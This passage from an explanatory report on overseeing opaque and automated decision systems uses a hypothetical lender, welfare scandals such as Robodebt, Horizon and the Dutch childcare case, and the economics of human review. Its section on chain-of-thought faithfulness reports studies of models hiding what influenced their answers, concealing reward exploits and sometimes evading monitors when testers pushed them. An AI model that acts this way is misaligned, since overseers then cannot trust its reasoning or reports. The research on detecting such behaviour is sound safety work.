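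London is right that the lender shouldn't hold B to a standard its loan officers would fail. An officer who blames a refusal on "patchy employment" may have acted on a hunch. But the comparison with medicine depends on being able to check outcomes. A clinical trial compares patients who received the treatment with patients who did not. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it deliberately lends to some of them. B could wrongly refuse a whole group for years without the lender seeing the error in its repayment data. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas the vendor can change B and the economy can change too. London's argument works best when conditions are stable and the results of nearly every case are known soon. Software that looks for fractures in X-rays meets these conditions much better than a credit model does.

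Human reasoning is also easier to probe than a language model's. A manager can ask a loan officer whether she would have lent to an applicant if the applicant had spent five years in one job, then check whether her later decisions match her answer. A language model will also answer such a question fluently, and researchers have studied whether its answers describe what produced the decision.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

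Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. If this reasoning were faithful, meaning that it reflected the computation behind the answer, staff could read it to find out why C halved an instalment rather than cutting it by a third.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. As Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, including a user's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful passages were longer than the faithful ones,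 so detail does not indicate that an account is reliable. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking passages but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a deployer who sees only the answer would usually miss the acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little,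 but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too wide for the choice of classifier to explain.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in models' responses to standard questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and constructs a different argument each time. Models with extended thinking did better than others but were still sometimes unfaithful.

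Mayne and colleagues asked a more practical question, which was whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

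(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the score is 20 per cent, because their error rate has fallen by a fifth (0.04/0.20). Over 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations that stronger outside models wrote for the same answers, so they seem to contain some information that an observer couldn't work out alone.

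However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and its stated principle was to avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues present their results as a positive case, which holds for patterns over many decisions. The results are much less reassuring for a decision about a single borrower, because nothing shows which explanations are misleading.

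The most recent models may reveal less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If some of those flags came from reading the chain of thought, the drop could partly reflect less incriminating text rather than better behaviour. Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

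Even a faithful chain of thought helps only if the reader can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge other models' analyses of software security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, it reached the right verdict 42 per cent of the time, while always voting "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across three models, it identified only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but not hopeless.

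### What interpretability research can show a deployer

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's computation without relying on what the model writes about itself. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which was used to get the figures on test awareness, works on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training favours text that allows a close reconstruction.

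Tools like this can sometimes help find the cause of an error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoder helped Anthropic's researchers trace the fault to particular training data. In a controlled test, they gave a small model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the data that had instilled the motive identified it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they used the autoencoder, compared with less than 3 per cent when they used other tools. Even with the autoencoder, at least 85 per cent of attempts failed.

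Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder's texts can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details, and that running it over every word of a long transcript takes too much computation. A critique, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, raises doubts about the training target. A version that started from implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal versions, although 99.3 per cent of the statements it produced were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the text is true. Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Some of its readings are noisy, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that filters out much of the noise.

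Two leading interpretability teams have scaled back their ambitions. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), explain that Google DeepMind's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand how models work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Interpretability research now gives deployers useful leads about a model's general tendencies, mostly through the developer. It can't yet certify that C is safe or establish why C halved one borrower's instalment. The lender couldn't run these tools on C in any case, because it rents the language model and has no access to its activations.

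### Opacity that comes from vendors

Vendors can have a commercial reason to keep their models opaque. Rudin sees no clear way for a company to profit from a three-line rule that anyone could copy, so a vendor may prefer to sell a complicated model even where a simple one would work as well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* reports that Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin writes that black-box pollution models have already caused harm by rating highly polluted air as safe to breathe. People who relied on those ratings had no way to check them.

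Secrecy can worsen the problem of faithfulness in language models, because some providers release a summary of the chain of thought and withhold the original. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may omit the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how well founded an answer is, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If C's model switched between two repayment plans in its reasoning, the lender's staff might see only a confident argument for one.

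Providers have some good reasons for withholding raw chains of thought. Competitors could train their own models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and independent verifiers. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with the evaluator METR. A consumer lender wouldn't qualify, so it depends on what developers choose to publish. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set would cover reasoning that the model made up after settling on an answer, text that helps the computation without describing it, and messages hidden in the choice of words.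 No single test detects all three. The companies also use different methods, which makes it hard to compare models before buying.

Vendor secrecy also weakens the lender's own testing. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recognises that one organisation in a supply chain may not know or control everything that affects a system's risk. If B's vendor retrains the model without telling anyone, the lender's 3,000 clean tests apply to a model it no longer uses, and the lender has no reason to repeat them.

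## How much does the type of system matter beside what it is used for?

One view is that oversight should depend mainly on the stakes of a system's use rather than on the type of system. For example, an opaque system that chooses background music for a shop can run all year without supervision, because a poor choice of song does little harm. On this view, rules should be neutral between technologies, so a spreadsheet and a neural network that decide the same benefit claims would face the same duties. The EU's AI Act is closer to this view, since it classifies most systems by use.

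One argument for this approach is that someone who receives a false demand for $3,000 faces the same loss, and needs the same right of appeal, whether the mistake came from simple arithmetic or a learned model. Another is that definitions of technology leave gaps. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) distinguishes automated decision-making, where software replaces an official's decision, from AI, which produces outputs "without explicit programming". Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that Carney examines, was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A law that covered only AI would therefore have missed it. Such a law could also reward an organisation for choosing an older technique that made worse decisions.

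### Robodebt's simple arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used Robodebt to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax data and averaged it, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains.

Suppose a woman has no income for 20 fortnights, claims benefits only for those 20, and then earns $2,600 a fortnight for the remaining 6. Her yearly income of $15,600 averages $600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, calculating from the average would suggest that the government overpaid her by $225 a fortnight, or $4,500 in all, even though she owes nothing.

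Anyone who can follow that sum can see the flaw, and Carney says the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes. The scheme still raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement. The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission into the scheme also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

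The commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Recipients had to disprove the debts. Robodebt was therefore like System A, the lender's affordability check, in that it was easy to read and could act without approval. It shows that a readable system can still be unsafe, and it is consistent with the idea that autonomy raises risk. A false debt of A$2,200 is serious for someone on benefits, but the harm became national because the government sent out hundreds of thousands of false debts without review.

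Many people who had no part in the calculation understood the rule. LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that officials in one department warned another department in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the royal commission found the proposal misleading. Tribunals then ruled against averaging in many cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts, but the scheme continued.

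The commissioner was dismayed by the dishonesty and collusion that had hidden the scheme's lack of legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). She also found that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other institutional checks had not hindered the scheme. Her recommendations included better ways for frontline staff to raise problems and a system for bringing important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention.

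### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. It was conventional software that did not learn from data. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran it.

Suppose a bug in Horizon records a customer's £1,000 deposit twice. The sub-postmaster can count her cash and see that it is £1,000 below Horizon's total, but she cannot tell from the count which figure is wrong. To find out, she would need detailed transaction records and knowledge of the software's faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled both. Horizon was opaque to her because this information was kept secret and she lacked the expertise, even if a programmer with full access could have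 traced the fault.

The Post Office scandal led to about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, according to *The Post Office scandal in numbers* (The Independent). Some sub-postmasters went to prison. The public inquiry concluded that the scandal had probably driven at least 13 people to suicide, according to *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* (Scottish Legal News). The legal blog ObiterJ (2025) records that the High Court gave judgment on the software in December 2019 and that a 2024 Act dealt with quashing the convictions.

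Horizon had hardly any autonomy over these outcomes. Post Office staff demanded the money, prosecutors brought the charges and courts convicted. These human checks failed because the people involved trusted the figures or claimed to. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams, who chaired the inquiry, attributes the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. He found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). The sub-postmasters had good reason to challenge the figures but no means of doing so.

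A law about learned models would not have covered Horizon, which supports the case for technology-neutral rules. But Horizon also shows why sorting systems by use is difficult. It was nominally bookkeeping software, but the stakes became grave because the Post Office relied on its totals in criminal trials. An assessor who rated it at purchase could easily have rated it too low.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

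Supporters of rules based on the type of system often point to the Netherlands. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. From 2013 the benefits office had used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box and recommends that the Dutch government avoid black-box systems in high-risk settings and ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions with legal effect.

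The Dutch data protection authority describes the mechanism in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the authority found its use discriminatory.

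Inside the organisation, however, the model was less opaque than the label "black box" suggests. Training produced a scorecard that listed each indicator and its points, and the authority obtained eight such scorecards from 2016 to 2019. Nationality had its own line until October 2018, when the office removed it, saying that it no longer helped to predict errors. Someone with access to the scorecard could have objected to that line years earlier, but the caseworkers who dealt with its consequences every day had no chance to.

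The model also accounts for only part of the harm, as Amnesty acknowledges. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), the benefits office's own study, counts almost 93,000 childcare and housing applications that the model selected, from more than 80,000 people. About 5,500 of those people are recognised victims of the scandal, so most of the wrongly accused parents seem to have come under suspicion in some other way.

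Rules as simple as Robodebt's caused much of the damage. A missing signature could cost a family all the childcare benefits it had received. If the authorities had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments.

Only staff could change or stop a benefit, so the model had a human in the loop throughout. Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. This is weak reassurance, because the study did not assess whether any decision was right and one of its two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. Staff also often skipped a safeguard. Before stopping a benefit, they should have sent a reminder to anyone who had not fully answered a request for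 documents. They did so in 71 of 221 such cases among the sampled childcare applications that the model had selected, and in 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The model influenced who faced this treatment, but its harshness came from the rules and the people applying them.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to learn from the national scandal. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model, an "explainable boosting machine", added up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff could see how much each one mattered. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias, and later gave journalists the model.

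Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a trial without consequences for applicants, in which the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. The city gave some training examples more weight and others less, and most of the gap disappeared. But when it used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations, though the city had built it to reduce them.

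Staff could not have determined in advance, by reading the model, whether it would be fair to women. They could see how much an extra address added to a score, but the effect on women depended on which women applied that summer and on their circumstances. The city found the problem by comparing results between groups, which it could also have done with a black box. It still had to choose a measure for the comparison. In the first version, 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants whom the model flagged had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch, so by that measure the model was harder on the Dutch.

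The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications, and returned to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Its own tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This is a good argument for rules that apply to models and people alike, because strict duties that apply only to models can leave an equally biased human process unexamined. Benefit recipients and advocates on the city's Participation Council had a more basic objection, which a more readable model could not have answered. They wrote that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate.

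### Similar stakes, different harm

Robodebt, the Dutch model and Smart Check all looked for errors in welfare claims, so a scheme that classified systems only by use would have grouped them together. Robodebt ran for years and produced 794,000 false debts, while Smart Check ran for three months. Amsterdam had decided beforehand to judge the Smart Check pilot on bias and accuracy. It measured both, and an official with the power to stop the pilot did so. The cases show that what a system is used for leaves much of the harm unexplained, but four cases, three of them notorious, cannot establish how often readable systems fail compared with opaque ones.

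What a system is used for determines how much harm each error does. Autonomy and opacity affect how many errors take effect, how long they continue and who can detect them. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a loan applicant $1,000, and a lender's system makes ten a month. The harm comes to $10,000 if staff can see how the system works and correct the fault within a month, but $120,000 if the fault stays hidden for a year. If the lender also has a system that suggests articles on its website, and each bad suggestion costs a reader 10 cents, ten a month for a year would cost readers $12 in total, too little to justify an afternoon of staff time.

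The lender therefore needs to consider both the stakes and the type of system, and some scoring methods combine them. Rules that consider the type of system can still be neutral between technologies, because software other than AI can also be autonomous or opaque. Without mentioning machine learning, a rule that applied whenever software issued demands without review would have covered Robodebt, and one that applied whenever people could not check the evidence against them would have covered Horizon.

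Readability protects people only when somebody with authority acts on what they read. The tribunal members who rejected income averaging could cancel individual debts, but they could not stop the scheme. If an analyst at the lender notices that one of System A's rules keeps excluding seasonal workers, she needs a manager who will listen and can suspend the rule. Without one, System A's two readable pages protect those applicants little better than System B's 800 trees would.

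## Does a system that cannot be fully verified need more oversight, or a different kind?

The usual argument for more oversight is that testing can't rule out every error, so people have to catch the remaining errors once the system is in use. The lender doesn't know how many errors remain in System B, its credit model, since even 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in a thousand. If the lender doesn't pay people to look for errors, many of the errors that nobody finds will harm applicants. On this view, the less an organisation can verify before it uses a system, the more it should check afterwards. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) likewise calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

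The argument also assumes that reviewers can recognise an error when they see one, and this assumption is often its weakest part when the system is opaque.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose B's recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, and each wrong decision causes a loss of *L*. A loan officer who reviews the case catches and corrects an error with probability *d*, at a cost of *c* per case. Without review, the expected loss per case is *pL*. With review it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost *c*. Review is therefore worth its cost when

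*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000, a review takes $12 worth of an officer's time, and officers catch 30 per cent of B's errors. If B is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.3 × $2,000, or $3, which is less than the review costs. Reviews break even at an error rate of 2 per cent, and at 3 per cent each one saves an expected $18 and is worth doing.

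This formula depends only on the average value of *p*, so uncertainty about *p* does not by itself make review more valuable. If the lender thinks 0.5 and 3 per cent are equally likely, the average is 1.75 per cent and a review saves $10.50, slightly less than it costs. If it thinks 3 per cent is twice as likely as 0.5 per cent, a review saves $13. Uncertainty matters more if the lender can use early reviews to learn which rate is right and then decide whether to continue, but that again requires reviewers who recognise errors.

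The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that $300 of the $2,000 is the lender's lost profit, and the applicant loses the other $1,700 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. A lender that counts only its own loss will value the review at $2.70, though it is worth $18 overall, and skip it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies have a similar reason to deploy unverified systems, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

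Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they wrongly change a share *f* of B's correct recommendations, and each such mistake also costs *L*, the condition becomes

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fL* > *c*

With *p* at 3 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, reviews prevent $18 of loss per case but cause $19.40, so they would do harm even if they were free. With *f* at 0.2 per cent, they cause $3.88, and the review is still worth $12. Lonkar therefore recommends counting the correct outputs that reviewers change, as well as the errors they catch and miss. An override rate can't separate useful changes from harmful ones.

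A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends partly on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed another model's drafts. The reviewer caught 32 per cent of planted errors when it could look up one line, 48 per cent with three lookups and all of them with nine. The paper counts a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. On those figures, checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error (27 minutes ÷ 600). A single lookup saves time from about 1.6 per cent (3 ÷ (0.32 × 600)), so a brief check can be worthwhile when a thorough one isn't. The experiment did not test people, though *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked AI output more actively when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

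Accuracy also affects the catch rate, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). If B improved from 3 per cent errors to 0.5 per cent, and officers then caught 15 per cent of them instead of 30, the value of a review would fall from $18 to $1.50. Better accuracy doesn't always reduce the total harm. If applications triple while the error rate halves, the number of wrong decisions rises by half, and the lender has no more reviewers than before.

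### When reviewers cannot recognise the errors

Opacity makes errors harder to rule out, so review seems more necessary, but it also makes errors harder to recognise, which lowers *d*. If officers catch only 5 per cent of B's errors, a $12 review saves $3 even when B is wrong in 3 per cent of cases. B would have to be wrong in more than 12 per cent of cases for the review to pay for itself.

Adding reviewers achieves little. If a second officer also catches 5 per cent of errors, independently of the first, together they catch 9.75 per cent and the second review saves $2.85. In practice it would probably save less, because some errors can't be detected from the file, whoever reads it. An officer can catch a mistyped income by checking it against a payslip, but can't tell from any applicant's file that a loan broker has stopped turning away people with unstable work.

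*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this limit with a simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, raising the share of detectable errors it flagged from 60 to 100 per cent increased the number of jurisdictions that met the error target from 17 to 21. Even perfect detection of these errors did not expose the types of error that the AI could not detect. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. The figures depend on the simulation's assumed probabilities, but the limit would remain under other assumptions.

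Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation in 1983. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to monitor whether it works properly. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. The EDPS rejects using oversight as a safety net to justify deploying a defective system.

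### Green's critique and proposal

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from studies of how people use algorithms that none of these approaches offers reliable protection.

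He also argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that doubts an algorithm can adopt it anyway by assigning a person to oversee it. The person's presence reassures the public, and nobody has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting re-arrest, when sentencing. The court required judges to use their own discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and is otherwise useless. If the court doubted COMPAS's accuracy, it should have examined the tool more closely, since a judge's discretion doesn't make a score more accurate.

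Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the staff who used the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures in these arrangements are often outside the control of the person in the loop, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

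Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification showing that the use crosses no red line, that an algorithm suits the decision, and that this particular algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests. If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would also have to provide evidence that they could do the job. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and continued monitoring once the system is in use. In terms of the calculation above, the agency would have to measure *d* before relying on it.

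The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The disagreement is partly about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. Under a wider definition that includes audits and the power to stop a system, his proposal is also human oversight, but it starts earlier and involves people with more authority.

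### Replies to Green

Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. But he argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but would keep them and design institutions on the assumption that they will fail. His principles include justification, periodic mandates and collective decisions. He also distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who audit and correct decisions afterwards. Auditors have an advantage for B because they don't have to spot the error in a single file. Laux adds that researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence of overseers' biases is.

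*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it affects a patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who watches for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and can have the model retrained, works in the systemic layer. Another layer enforces regulations and contracts. The paper leaves open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

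Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people in the loop can have many roles, and recommend regulating the person and the AI system together rather than carelessly adding a person. An officer who catches hardly any of B's errors may still be useful to an applicant who wants someone to listen to her, but the lender can't count that officer as a control on those errors.

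Green's argument is strongest against an organisation that trusts a system mainly because somebody reviews it. It gives weaker support for returning to unaided human judgement, since Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases similar to those of the city's model. A private lender could also adopt only part of his proposal. It can test its reviewers and write a justification, but it has no electorate, so its board or a regulator would have to give approval.

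### Opaque processes with checkable outputs

An opaque process can still produce an output that is easy to check. For example, an AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker can test each step against fixed logical rules. If the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians can rely on it without knowing how the system found it or how often the system makes mistakes. They still need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

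Philosophers disagree about a related problem in science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can't have rationally grounded trust in one another's work when it depends on opaque AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that such trust doesn't require full transparency.

The lender has examples of every combination:

| | Staff can check the output | Staff cannot check the output when they need to |
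|---|---|---|
| **Readable process** | System A refuses an applicant. An officer can redo the sum. | A ten-factor scorecard predicts a default. An officer can add up the points but can't tell whether this applicant would repay. |
| **Opaque process** | System C, the hardship agent, copies a borrower's income from a payslip. A case worker can look at the payslip. | B recommends a refusal. An officer can't follow the model or tell whether the applicant would repay. |

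Replacing B with a scorecard would therefore help the lender find bad rules, but wouldn't let it check an individual prediction at the time of the decision. The lender can check B's approvals later, once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted, but it can't check B's refusals.

Catalini and colleagues base their economic model on the cost of checking. They divide work that is cheap to automate into a "Safe Industrial Zone", where checking is affordable, and a "Runaway Risk Zone", where it is not. They observe that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. Longer tasks cost more to check. When one AI system checks another, the two can share blind spots. A proof checker largely avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules.

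Organisations can sometimes make outputs easier to check without making the system itself more transparent. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six kinds of financial document work and scored 5,093 items, aiming to keep errors below 1 per cent after review. If the tool stated no confidence in its answers, staff had to check everything, because they had no basis for deciding what to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49 per cent, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Staff could check less because they had a better idea of where to look, even though the tool was no more accurate.

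This works better for some tasks than for others. When the models summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence was almost no help in telling which claims were correct. Ahuja also concludes that reviewing everything is worthwhile only where checking takes much less effort than doing the work. The lender could have C quote the sentence in a borrower's letter that supports each fact it uses, so that a case worker could check the facts quickly. But deciding whether the plan leaves the borrower enough to live on would take nearly as long as writing the plan.

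### What to do when nobody can check the output

If reviewers can recognise errors, an uncertain system may well need more reviewers, and the lender can use the formula to decide whether to add them. If they can't, the lender needs a different kind of oversight, one that reduces the expected loss without relying on someone to spot each mistake. With a 3 per cent error rate and a $2,000 loss per error, the expected loss is $60 per case. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent of errors saves $3 per case, while halving the damage from each error saves $30.

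The lender can lower the error rate by narrowing the task. For example, it could use B only for salaried applicants who want ordinary loans, if B has proved accurate for them, and have officers decide other cases without seeing B's score. It can lower the loss by limiting permissions, such as the size of loan that B's score can influence. Such limits protect people even if nobody notices an error. Keeping decisions reversible also helps, but only if somebody discovers the mistake in time. If the lender keeps a refused application open for 30 days, a correction in the second week can still get the applicant her loan.

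The lender can audit a sample of decisions to find mistakes. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), data protection authorities recommend considering this where decisions are too many or too fast for people to monitor each one. But if officers only reread 200 of B's files, they will miss the same errors as before. The audit needs evidence that was not in the files, such as what happened to the loans.

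For refusals, the lender would have to create that evidence. It could offer small loans to 200 randomly chosen applicants who passed A's affordability check but whom B would have refused. If B's estimates imply 50 defaults and only 20 occur, B is overestimating the risk for this group, although nobody can tell which refusals would have been wrong. The trial would cause some defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as the lender, so it should be no larger than necessary.

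The lender should also test its reviewers. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests "secret shopping", in which an organisation gives overseers incorrect decisions to see whether they notice. If officers find 3 of 60 planted errors, the estimate of *d* is 5 per cent. The true figure may be lower, since planted errors may be more obvious than B's real ones.

Appeals let the person affected supply evidence, such as a payslip that corrects the lender's records. The Global Privacy Assembly wants people to be able to request a timely human review and put their own case. Green objects that this leaves the work to people already harmed by the decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals and half of them succeed, appeals correct only 5 per cent of the errors, the same share as the officer who can't follow B. Appeals are still worth offering,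 because a run of successful ones can reveal a fault that affects people who never complained.

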